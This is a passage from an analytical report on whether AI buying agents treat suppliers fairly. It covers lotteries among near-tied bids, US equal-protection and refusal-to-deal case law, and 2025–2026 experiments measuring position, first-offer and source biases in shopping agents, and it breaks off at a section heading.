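A lottery gives everyone a chance each time, even if the slot never comes up again. But each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so a customer with a one-in-three chance will lose five in a row about 13% of the time. For a slot that recurs every month, it is probably best to draw once to set the order and then rotate. The agent should also use a random number generator that someone can check afterwards, because a language model asked to name a winner at random may pick some customers more often than others.

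### One quirk, many buyers

These procedures deal with one seller and its own customers, but Hale's problem involves 200 furniture makers whose agents run on the same slightly biased model. Each buyer has one contract to give, so none of them is dividing anything, and the unfairness appears only when someone adds up their decisions.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem at this point. On their account, a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. If a lender turns down good borrowers because of a quirk in its software, it loses money, but borrowers have no right to a lender that pursues its own profits efficiently. A decision based on race, however, wrongs the applicant, and so may one that departs from criteria the applicant relied on. A firm that spent two days writing a bid to published criteria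 would have a complaint if the decision departed from them.

When lenders judge applicants differently, a borrower rejected by one can try the next, but if they all use the same software, that borrower is rejected everywhere. Different products can have the same effect if their makers trained them on the same data. Exclusion from most of the jobs or loans in a market is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. If the exclusion is severe, even a rule that increases lenders' profits may not be justified. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make the decisions less uniform rather than find and remove every arbitrary feature.

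The argument is weaker for carton makers because it depends on how much an opportunity matters in a person's life, and only a company's owners and workers have lives in that sense. But the principal has grounds to complain if its agent awards even one contract because of a quirk.

### The case for drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base their proposal in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason to give something to a particular person. Need, desert and merit can all create claims. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome thinks fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. It would then be odd for a patient with only a slightly weaker claim to have no chance at all. So chances should rise with the strength of the claim, without dropping to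 zero for weaker ones.

A weighted lottery does this by giving each claimant a chance equal to its share of the total claims. If Hale used the October orders as weights for the press slot, the tea merchant would have one chance in six, the bakery one in three and the brewery one in two. This applies the proportional rule to something that can't be divided. If the prize were all 300 pallets, over many draws the tea merchant would win an average of 50 pallets per draw, the bakery 100 and the brewery 150.

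Their second argument is that a model only estimates how strong someone's claim is, so if many decision-makers always pick the highest estimates, their mistakes hurt the same people every time. If ten buyers' agents all slightly favour Dunmore over Hale, an equally good carton maker, and always pick the one they favour, Hale gets none of the ten contracts. If each agent tossed a coin instead, the chance of Hale getting none would be 1 in 1,024.

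Jain and colleagues tested a milder version in simulations. Several decision-makers each selected a quarter of the applicants, using slightly noisy estimates of the applicants' claims. In a partial lottery, the top eighth of applicants got places outright and the next quarter drew lots for the remaining places. When most claims were close to average, this lowered the expected success rate among those selected by about 2%. With at least three decision-makers, it also led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of applicants rejected by all of them.

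They also used Swiss records on 78,294 unemployed people to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year, and so who should get help first. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8%. In another method, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave places directly to people whom all 11 placed in the top quarter. The rest entered a lottery, with better odds the more models had placed them in that quarter. For one type of model, this awarded about a third of the places by lottery, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%.

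A buying agent could borrow this last idea by evaluating the same bids several times, shuffling their order each time. If the same firm won every time, the agent could award it the contract. If the winner kept changing, the agent would have good evidence of a near tie and could draw lots among the winners with very little harm to its principal.

### Objections to randomising

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can produce a terrible result when claims are very unequal. For example, a patient who will lose a finger without a medicine could win it over one who will die without it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and therefore propose partial lotteries that leave out the very strong and very weak claims. But this reintroduces the sharp cutoff that Broome disliked. In their simulations, applicants just outside the top 37.5% had no chance. The change still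 seems worthwhile, because the people just below the new cutoff have weaker claims than those just below the old one, but it does not fully satisfy Broome's principle.

Others reject the idea of claims because nobody can measure them. The reply in the paper is that any method of allocation has to measure something, and that uncertainty is a reason not to be rigid. This reply is reasonable but only partly answers the objection. The claims of Hale's customers are fairly easy to measure because their contracts state quantities. Bidders' claims are much harder to measure, and it is not obvious that a bidder has any claim to a contract beyond proper consideration of its bid.

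The principal's interests also count against randomising. If Ostrow's bid is clearly the best, an agent that draws lots gives away the furniture maker's money to spread opportunities among strangers. Jain and colleagues answer that the loss may not be real when the estimates are so uncertain. That is a good answer for nearly tied bids, and a specification could reasonably require a draw between them. But it doesn't justify drawing lots when the gap is five cents a carton, unless the principal has agreed to pay for the fairness.

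Deliberate randomness is necessary even though human buyers have always been inconsistent. Judges, for example, often disagree about the same case, and even with their own earlier decisions. But human inconsistency does not spread bad luck evenly, since shared prejudices can lead many people to reject the same applicants. It also disappears once the buyers hand their decisions to the same model.

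Finally, a lottery is the wrong tool when nothing scarce is being divided. Jain and colleagues give the example of criminal trials, where each defendant should get a verdict based on the evidence, whatever happens to the others. Commerce has similar questions, such as whether a supplier's cartons are safe for food or whether the buyer owes Dunmore the amount on its invoice. An agent should answer these separately for each firm, and should never decide which invoices to pay by drawing lots.

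## Where the law declines to compare: Olech, Engquist and the freedom to choose a supplier

The furniture maker that needs cartons is a private company with no market power and no shortage to manage, so the law leaves it almost entirely free to choose its supplier. It can pick Hale because Hale's bid is best, or because the two owners play tennis together. It can drop Hale next year because the owners have fallen out, as long as it honours their contract. It may not turn Dunmore down because of the owner's race, but it may do so for a silly reason, and it doesn't have to tell Dunmore what the reason was. If the furniture maker doesn't owe its bidders even-handed treatment, it is hard to see why its agent should.

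### The freedom to refuse

The classic American statement of this freedom is in *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919). Colgate, a soap manufacturer, announced the prices at which dealers could resell its products and refused to supply those who ignored them. The government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and lost in the Supreme Court. The Court held that unless a private trader intends to create or maintain a monopoly, the Act leaves it free to "exercise his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". Colgate was a seller, but *Resale Price Maintenance*, an early law article, treats it as obvious that a trader is equally free to refuse to buy.

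The Supreme Court gave the reasons much later, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called Trinko. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 statute required it to share the network with rivals. A law firm that used one of those rivals, AT&T, complained that Verizon filled orders for its own customers first and left many of its rivals' orders unfilled. The Court had to decide whether this broke antitrust law as well as the statute.

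The Court decided that it did not. Firms have less incentive to build something valuable if they must share it. Judges who ordered a firm to deal would have to act as "central planners" and set the price, quantity and other terms. Making competitors negotiate also gives them a chance to collude. Regulators had already imposed about $13 million in penalties on Verizon, so antitrust law had little to add.

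Most of this has little to do with cartons, because Hale does not compete with the furniture maker or want a share of anything it has built, and no regulator supervises carton purchases. The point about central planning does apply, because a court that ordered the furniture maker to deal with Hale would have to decide how many cartons it must take and at what price. Some experts consulted for the Justice Department's *Competition and Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in 2009, suggested courts could copy the terms a firm already gives others. That might settle the price of a standard carton, but not whether the furniture maker should buy from Hale at all.

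### Eighteen extra feet

Governments have less freedom than private firms because the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution applies to them. The Supreme Court case *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) began when Grace Olech and her husband asked their village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded an easement, or right to use their land, over a strip 33 feet wide, but asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Olechs objected, and three months later the village accepted 15 feet from them too.

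Olech sued over the delay and the demand, claiming that the village was taking revenge for an earlier lawsuit that she and her husband had won against it. She did not claim that it had treated her worse because of her race, sex or membership in any other group. The Court let her suit go ahead because a person can bring a claim as a "class of one" if the government intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Her allegations were enough even without the claim of revenge.

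The comparison made the case simple because the village itself had set the width of the strip needed for a water pipe and eventually accepted that width from Olech, so nobody else had to work it out. The rule also requires neither a protected attribute nor market power. It therefore comes closer than most American law to covering a supplier that an agent ignores for no good reason, although it binds only governments.

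Justice Breyer agreed with the result but worried that the rule might turn any mistake by a zoning board into a constitutional case, since zoning decisions nearly always treat one landowner differently from another. He thought the alleged ill will distinguished Olech's case from ordinary mistakes. A supplier challenging an AI agent could seldom meet a requirement to show ill will, because an agent can disadvantage a supplier without any hostility, for example by skipping the fifth bid on every list.

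### One driver among many

Eight years later the Court sharply limited Olech. Anup Engquist worked in a laboratory at Oregon's Department of Agriculture. A manager said that Engquist "would be gotten rid of", gave a colleague with less relevant experience a post she had applied for, and was later involved in laying her off in a reorganisation. A jury rejected her claims of discrimination by race, sex and national origin, but found that the manager and the colleague had treated her differently from similar employees for "arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons". It awarded her $425,000 on this and other claims.

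In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims. Chief Justice Roberts explained that *Olech* had involved a clear standard, 15 feet, so any departure from it was easy to see. The older cases behind *Olech* were similar. In one, officials had assessed one taxpayer's property at 100% of its value and all other property at 55%. By contrast, decisions about employees rest on many factors that are hard to put into words or numbers, such as whether colleagues get along. When officials have such discretion, Roberts wrote, treating similar people differently is "an accepted consequence of the discretion granted".

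His example was a traffic officer on a busy highway where many people speed and nothing distinguishes one speeder from another. The officer can stop only some of them. A driver who gets a ticket cannot object that the others got away, even if the officer does not know why he picked that car. The driver could object if the officer chose by race or sex.

Roberts also had a practical argument. He accepted that few employees would win such cases, but said that governments would have to defend every one and courts would have to search them all for the few with merit.

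Justice Stevens, dissenting with two others, thought that Roberts had confused discretion with arbitrariness. Discretion means choosing between rational options, and if they are evenly balanced, a coin toss is acceptable. The officer had a good reason to ticket any speeder and a good reason not to chase them all, so a random choice was rational. Oregon, by contrast, offered no reason for dismissing Engquist and expressly denied that her work had anything to do with it. Stevens also doubted that a flood of lawsuits would follow, because courts had dealt with only about 150 such employment cases since Olech.

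Stevens seems right about the officer, but his position would not help a losing carton maker much, even against a public buyer. Under the test he wanted to keep, any conceivable rational reason defeats the claim, including one the official never had in mind. If an agent chose Dunmore only because it was first on the list, its principal's lawyers could point out that Dunmore was also cheapest. Had Ostrow been first, they could have pointed to its faster delivery.

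The coin toss is also a poor description of an agent's quirks. A coin gives every bidder the same chance, but an agent that favours the first name on the list gives the fifth a worse chance every time. It resembles an officer who believes he stops cars at random but nearly always stops red ones. Roberts's reasoning would probably protect that officer, since drivers of red cars are not a protected group, but his example is appealing because we assume the officer chooses haphazardly.

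### Asphalt, tow trucks and grants

Appeals courts soon applied Engquist to businesses that sell to the government. The Eleventh Circuit's *Douglas Asphalt Co. v. Qore, Inc.* (2008) concerned a Georgia paving contractor. The state's transportation department decided that Douglas had put too little lime in the asphalt it laid on two interstate highways. Douglas said the tests were faulty and refused to replace the asphalt. When the department invited bids to repave one of the roads, Douglas bid lowest. The department rejected all the bids and invited new ones, and Douglas again bid lowest.

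According to Douglas, the department then awarded it the contract but never notified it. The winner had only a few days to accept, and when the deadline passed, the department gave the contract to the second-lowest bidder and told that firm the same day.

The Eleventh Circuit had "little trouble" extending Engquist to contractors. It reasoned that a government needs broad discretion over the firms it hires, as it does over employees, and can end either relationship for no reason unless a contract, a statute or the constitution restricts it. The judges added that the two bidders were not comparable anyway, because the department thought Douglas had a record of poor work and nothing suggested that it thought the same of its rival.

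That second argument justifies less than the court thought. Douglas's record was a reason to reject its bid, and Georgia law let the department insist on a "reliable" bidder, but neither justified accepting the bid and then staying silent until the offer lapsed. The two firms may not have deserved the contract equally, but they had the same need to know that they had won it.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Integrity Collision Center v. City of Fulshear* (2016), a Texas police chief had drawn up a list of firms to call when the police impounded vehicles, including two firms and leaving out two others without any formal process. The trial judge ordered the city to add the other two and write neutral criteria for the list. The Fifth Circuit reversed, reasoning that a city's choice of towing companies is discretionary, like its choice of staff. The Fifth Circuit (2018) later applied this reasoning to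 a driver whom a city had removed from such a list. On this view, the excluded firms had no constitutional right to neutral criteria, which are a large part of what a behavioural specification would give an agent.

A losing bidder also cannot easily avoid Engquist by describing itself as part of a group. The Eleventh Circuit rejected an equal-protection claim from a company that said it belonged to a group of bidders without political connections to the city.

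*Engquist* does not cover every decision officials make. In *Analytical Diagnostics v. Kusel* (2010), a case involving a laboratory and state health officials, the Second Circuit rejected a lower court's view that *Engquist* bars every class-of-one claim about a discretionary decision. Property owners also still bring class-of-one claims. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of one about selective enforcement of a building code.

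Having discretion also does not make a forbidden reason lawful. In *African People's Education and Defense Fund, Inc. v. Pinellas County* (2026), a Florida county had revoked a charity's $36,801 grant for radio equipment after a commissioner argued for putting people before "products and things". The charity, which served a black community, replied that at least four organisations serving mostly white communities had received grants for products and things. The Eleventh Circuit revived the charity's claims of racial discrimination and of retaliation for its political associations. The charity used the comparison to show that the stated reason was probably not the real one, not to argue that every applicant must get the same treatment. Someone auditing an agent's explanations could use comparisons in the same way.

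### When the buyer is software

Roberts's practical argument is much weaker when nobody has to sue. A company can check 10,000 of its own agent's decisions without having to defend any of them in court, and if only three are suspicious, the search has used only some computing time.

The difficulty of explaining a judgment also matters less when an AI agent makes it. Engquist's manager could not repeat his decision with a different employee in her place, so the jury had to infer his motives from what he had said and done. The furniture maker can rerun its agent on the same bids with the names swapped and see whether the same name still wins, however the agent explains its choice.

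Such a test can show that a fact influenced the decision, but not whether it should have. Suppose the agent picks Hale when Hale's messages are friendly and Ostrow when Hale's messages are curt. Somebody still has to decide whether friendliness should matter when choosing a firm to deliver cartons every week for three years. It might, since a helpful supplier is easier to deal with when a delivery goes wrong.

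How far Roberts's argument applies therefore depends on the agent's instructions. If the furniture maker has asked for the best combination of price and delivery time, many of the agent's duties are as clear as the 15-foot easement. An agent that asks Dunmore and Ostrow about pallets, but not Hale, has departed from a standard anyone can check. If the furniture maker has asked for "a supplier we will enjoy working with", there is much less to check the agent's conduct against, and its job is closer to that of Engquist's manager.

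The discretion argument also assumes that someone meant to entrust the decision-maker with the judgment in question. Oregon wanted its managers to judge people, and the furniture maker wants its agent to judge carton bids, but it presumably did not ask the agent to favor the first name on a list. Companies tolerate the odd tastes of the people they hire partly because those tastes are hard to detect and come with useful experience. Both reasons are weaker for a software quirk that a test can find and the developer might be able to remove.

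The speeding example also assumes that the next officer will probably stop somebody else. If every officer used software that always picked the same car, that car's driver would be fined every time. Hale is in roughly the same position with the 200 furniture makers whose agents share a biased model.

Antitrust law treats joint refusals to deal more severely than individual ones. In Trinko, the Supreme Court observed that concerted action is more dangerous to competition and easier to remedy, since a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms without estimating a market price. But the 200 furniture makers have not agreed on anything, and most do not know which model the others use, so a court would probably treat them as 200 buyers, each free to choose its own supplier.

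### The principal's right to be choosy

A defender of that freedom can answer that it never depended on how hard a buyer's reasons are to check. If the furniture maker's owner openly admitted to buying from Hale out of friendship, no court would order the company to buy from Ostrow instead. Ostrow has no better complaint if a test finds the same preference in the company's agent. Basing the duty on testability would also be strange, because the furniture maker would owe its bidders more if it used an agent than if it sent the owner's nephew, and it could reduce its obligations by choosing an agent that is harder to test.

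This answer is convincing for preferences the principal has, such as the furniture maker's 2% margin in favour of its current supplier. But if the furniture maker has no view about Hale and the agent marks Hale down anyway, respecting the agent's choice does not protect the furniture maker's freedom and may cost it money. The agent could therefore treat suppliers even-handedly by default, unless the principal instructs it otherwise. That would preserve the freedom recognised in Colgate, where the manufacturer had announced its conditions before it refused to supply any particular buyer.

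Overriding the default would still have drawbacks. Some preferences are hard to state, as Roberts pointed out, and an owner may not want a written record of dropping Dunmore over a family quarrel. The agent should therefore accept "do not buy from Dunmore" without asking for a reason, unless it has evidence that the reason is unlawful.

A protection that the furniture maker can waive is arguably part of the agent's loyalty to its principal rather than a duty to Hale. That view is mostly right for a single purchase but less satisfactory for 200 buyers, because a bias that costs each of them a fraction of a cent per carton gives none of them much reason to look for it, while Hale may lose most of its customers. Only the developer can correct the bias for all the buyers at once, and it can do so without overruling what any of them actually wants.

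## Identical sellers in a different order: Magentic Marketplace and the ACES shopping tests

Much of the argument in the legal cases was about whether two businesses were comparable. Experimenters can avoid that argument by inventing identical businesses, or by shuffling real products so that a good one is as likely to come last as first. An agent that treats them evenly should then choose each position about equally often. Two research teams tested this in 2025, and both found that agents can favour whichever option comes first for no good reason.

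### Three identical restaurants

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. For example, a customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a list of businesses, messages some of them, receives priced offers (called proposals) and pays for one. The purchase succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and the lower the price, the better.

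To test for position bias, a preference for a particular place in a list, the researchers had the search return three identical businesses and varied only their order. Equal treatment would have given each position a third of the sales. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

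These results seem to come from only about 15 purchases per model in each market, since nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth. If Qwen3-4B chose the third restaurant in 8 of 14 purchases, an agent with no preference would choose it at least that often about 6% of the time. Its result for contractors is harder to attribute to chance, because such an agent would reach 10 or more out of 15 less than 1% of the time. With so few purchases, the stronger models could also have a moderate bias that their even results don't show.

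### The first offer to arrive

The researchers also looked at the order in which proposals arrived. Here every model that managed to buy anything favoured the first one. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's web summary of the study, gives these shares of purchases:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
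| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Equal treatment | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 was the least biased. When buying from contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Bansal and colleagues report that the first proposal usually has a 10- to 30-fold advantage. With 15 purchases, the exact ratio means little, because it depends on whether the third proposal won once or never. But the bias is hard to doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently took the first proposal in at least 13 of 15 purchases. An agent with no preference would do that in about one of every 32,000 sets of 15 purchases.

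The paper's abstract describes this as an advantage for response speed "over quality", but the three businesses were identical, so the test couldn't show whether speed outweighs quality. Taking the first of three identical offers doesn't hurt the customer, and if a different business replies first each day, all three end up with similar sales. Taking the first offer becomes a problem when the offers differ or one business is always faster. If Hale's agent always replies to the furniture maker in two seconds and Dunmore's takes four, Hale could win nearly every order, even when Dunmore is cheaper.

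Another of the team's experiments suggests that customers lose from this. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that first-proposal bias contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer early. They did not test this separately, and the longer lists may have confused the models instead.

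### Eight products on a shuffled page

The second experiment, from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), uses a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). The agent sees a page with eight products in two rows of four and has to choose one that would suit a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines.

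The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the order was random, any advantage of the top row came from its position, whereas in a real shop the products at the top may be there because they are better.

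To separate the influences on each choice, the researchers used a standard statistical model called a conditional logit. It gives each product j on the page a score:

Uⱼ = position + labels + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(number of reviews) + θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the product's own appeal, such as its brand and description, and ln is the natural logarithm. The full model also has a random term, so the scores give probabilities rather than certain choices. The probability that the agent chooses product j is:

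P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

The researchers then found the values for position, price and the other factors that best fitted the agent's choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the agent was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it.

The same formula gives the shares that eight identical products would get. Equal treatment would mean 12.5% for each.

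| Model | Best place on the page | Share | Worst place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns, so no single position on the page was best with every model. The bias also appeared when the researchers gave the agents a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose the first of eight identical products as the last, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

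The agents did respond sensibly to price and quality. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, a 10% price cut raised that chance to about 12%. Adding 0.1 to its rating raised it to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% with GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" label had a larger effect for two of the models, raising the chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A real shop might award that label for quality, but here it was assigned at random. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to 8 or 9%.

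Allouah and colleagues also worked out how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, if it moved from the bottom row to the top. It could charge 113% more with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two higher figures are rough, because only about 1% of the random price changes in the experiment doubled a price or more.

### New versions and new instructions

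Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while the researchers were writing up their results. They repeated some of the tests and found that the position bias had reversed. With two identical products, one above the other, the preview version would have chosen the lower one 52% of the time, and the official release would have chosen the upper one 64% of the time.

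The update also changed which products sold, even though the products and their prices stayed the same. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of its share, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A supplier that lost orders like this would have no way of knowing why, and its customers might not know either.

A model's behavior can change even if its name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the upper of two identical products grew from 59% to 66%, while the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. A company that checks its agent only at installation could therefore miss a bias that appears a month later.

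Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the upper product fell from 78% to 74%, GPT-4.1's from 75% to 73% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66% to 60%.

Also telling the agent that the customer was price-sensitive worked better. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 then chose the upper product 65% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 45% of the time, a slight preference for the lower one. In the text-only list, GPT-4.1's preference for the first place over the last almost disappeared. So the furniture maker can probably reduce its agent's position bias more by saying what it wants than by listing what the agent should disregard. But this depends on the buyer having a clear criterion, and one who cares equally about price, delivery and quality may benefit less from saying so.

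### Newer models and closer choices

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both experiments. The tests also omitted things that might reduce the bias. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace had no history with their customers, and the ACES agents could not open a product's page for more detail. Allouah and colleagues also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they were too slow for shopping.

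Research from 2026 suggests that position bias persists, but that its strength depends heavily on how close the choice is. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools. When two listings were identical, two small OpenAI models chose the first more often than the second, with a gap of 72 percentage points, while Claude tended to choose the second. For the smallest OpenAI model, the gap disappeared when only one tool could do the job.

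*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found something similar for headphones. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first-listed pair. But for the models that paid attention to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, far less than in ACES. It was worth more than 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which largely ignored price.

A bias worth 3.2% is larger than the difference between Dunmore's bid of 91 cents and Hale's of 92. Sellers in competitive markets often charge similar prices, so close choices are common, and position can decide them. On 20,000 cartons a month at 92 cents each, 3.2% is about $590.

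Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' preference for early options grew with the number of options, although it tested them on material such as medical records rather than product listings. List length might partly explain why GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed nearly even-handed with three businesses in Magentic Marketplace but not with eight products in ACES. The small number of purchases in Magentic Marketplace might also explain the difference.

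Human buyers may be as biased by position as AI agents, or more so. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents examined more listings than humans did, and a low rank had a smaller effect on whether they examined a listing, though they were least likely to examine those in the middle. In an experiment with song titles in random order, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found less position bias in most models than in people.

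This is a fair defence of using an agent, but it does less to justify leaving the agent's bias alone, because one model may steer all its users to the same place on the page. A platform could also sell that place. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to make money. The buyer was a formula with biases based partly on ACES. The platform learned to rank sellers partly by what they paid, and position bias alone reduced the customers' gains by 29.4%. With all the biases in the simulation active, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. It is uncertain how far this would happen with real agents, but if it did, the platform would earn money from an accidental bias and have little reason to remove it.

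Much less is known about whether newer models still take the first offer, because most of this research concerns lists rather than the order in which offers arrive. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book travel, treats the first-proposal effect as something a model must overcome before anyone can measure its preferences. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) controls for position when measuring preference for known names. Both precautions make sense because an agent's choices don't show what it prefers if it takes whatever comes first.

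### When being first is a good reason

Sometimes the principal wants speed. If the furniture maker will run out of cartons tomorrow and have to stop packing, its agent should accept the first adequate offer, because waiting an hour for a slightly lower price could cost more than it saves. The same applies if an offer is about to expire. The agent could first ask for more time, though, since sellers would otherwise learn to set very short deadlines.

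Most purchases are not like this. For an order of 20,000 cartons, an offer half a cent lower per carton saves $100, and waiting until the afternoon usually does no harm. The agent should also distinguish a quick reply from quick delivery. Ostrow's seven-day delivery is worth money to the furniture maker, but a reply that arrives two seconds before Hale's is not.

A prompt reply from a person can be a sign of a reliable supplier, but an automated one is weaker evidence. Its timing may depend on the seller's server, or on whether the seller's agent checked the stock before making an offer, in which case the buyer would be penalising sellers for being careful. It may also depend on the buyer. If the furniture maker's agent writes to Dunmore first, Dunmore will probably reply first, and the agent will then favour Dunmore because it contacted Dunmore first.

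An agent should therefore favor a business for replying sooner only if its principal has given it a reason to, such as "We need these by tomorrow." Otherwise, it should treat all replies that arrive within a reasonable period as equally prompt, much as public buyers do when they give every supplier the same deadline.

### Collecting the offers first

The simplest remedy for first-proposal bias is to make the agent wait. It would tell all three carton makers that it will decide at noon on Monday, and the software would hide their offers from it until then. Markets have long used a similar method, the batch auction, which settles all bids from a given period together so that their order of arrival does not matter. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the technical standards for AI agents let them find, identify and pay one another, but do not yet determine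 who gets something that several agents want.

Bansal and colleagues did not test whether waiting would help. Waiting should prevent an agent from buying before the other offers arrive, but the agent would then choose from a list, and position bias could affect its choice. If the software listed the offers in order of arrival, the first seller to reply might still have an advantage.

The agent can reduce that second bias by evaluating the offers in several orders and averaging the results. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this made models' judgments depend less on order without retraining, but warned that averaging does not correct the model's preferences or certify that its decisions are fair. Suppose an agent always picks the first bid. Each of the three carton makers comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each would win twice. The result would look balanced even though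 the agent had not compared any bids. So when the winner changes with the order, the agent may be ignoring the bids rather than choosing between nearly tied ones.

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a training method that considers several arrangements of the same question together and rewards a model less for being right in only one of them. The researchers tested it on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions and tasks in which a model judges answers. It is not yet known whether the method would work for an agent choosing suppliers.

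If the bias remains, a platform can spread its effect across sellers by giving each buyer's agent a separate random order. In the experiment with song titles, each agent saw its own random order, so a preference for early places did not help the same song every time. If 200 furniture makers' agents all received an alphabetical list of carton makers, Dunmore would always come before Hale and Ostrow. With separate random orders, each carton maker would come first about 67 times. That would be much fairer to the sellers, but an agent that picked the first name would still often buy the wrong cartons.

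## Favoured names and the model maker's own products: experiments on source, brand and provider

Random order does not help Hale if the agent prefers Dunmore's name wherever it appears. Unlike preferring the top of a list, preferring a name can be reasonable, since Dunmore's name may be a sign that its cartons arrive on time. Several experiments from 2026 found that agents favour certain websites and brands, and that some favour their own developers' services. The experiments differ on how easily a better offer can overcome these preferences.

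### Matching offers from different websites

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, twelve models acted as search agents. They handled 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. For each request, the agent ran a live web search, saw up to ten results and selected those worth showing to the user. Each result had a title, a short extract and a web address, and the agent could not open the page. The source of an offer was the website it came from, such as Walmart or eBay.

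A website could have a high success rate because its offers are better or appear higher on the page, rather than because of a preference for the website itself. The researchers therefore compared websites in four steps.

1. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the website's name or address. It agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other.
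2. The researchers paired results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements in the same search. Each was a matched pair, meaning two offers that are equal on every factor that is supposed to matter.
3. They repeated each search with the list rotated, until every result had appeared once in every position. They could then compare two results at the same position, for example by checking whether the agent selected Walmart's shirt when it was third and eBay's when that was third.
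4. They used these comparisons to rate each website with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their head-to-head results. It gives a website less credit for beating weak opponents.

In this model, each website has a rating β, and the average website's rating is 0. When websites i and j meet, the agent may select only i, only j, or both or neither, which counts as a tie. The probabilities of these three outcomes are proportional to exp(βᵢ), exp(βⱼ) and ν·exp((βᵢ + βⱼ)/2), where ν reflects how common ties are. A website's preference score against the average website is then:

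τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν·exp(β/2))

If ν were 2, a rating of 0.4 would give a score of about 0.10, so the agent would select that website's offers 10 percentage points more often than equally good offers from an average website. The researchers called a website preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed from the average by more than chance would explain, and neutral otherwise.

All twelve models preferred some websites and avoided others for all three kinds of request. Every model favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. Preferences were also largely similar across models, so a hotel site that loses bookings from one developer's agents may not recover them from another's.

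### When the better offer loses

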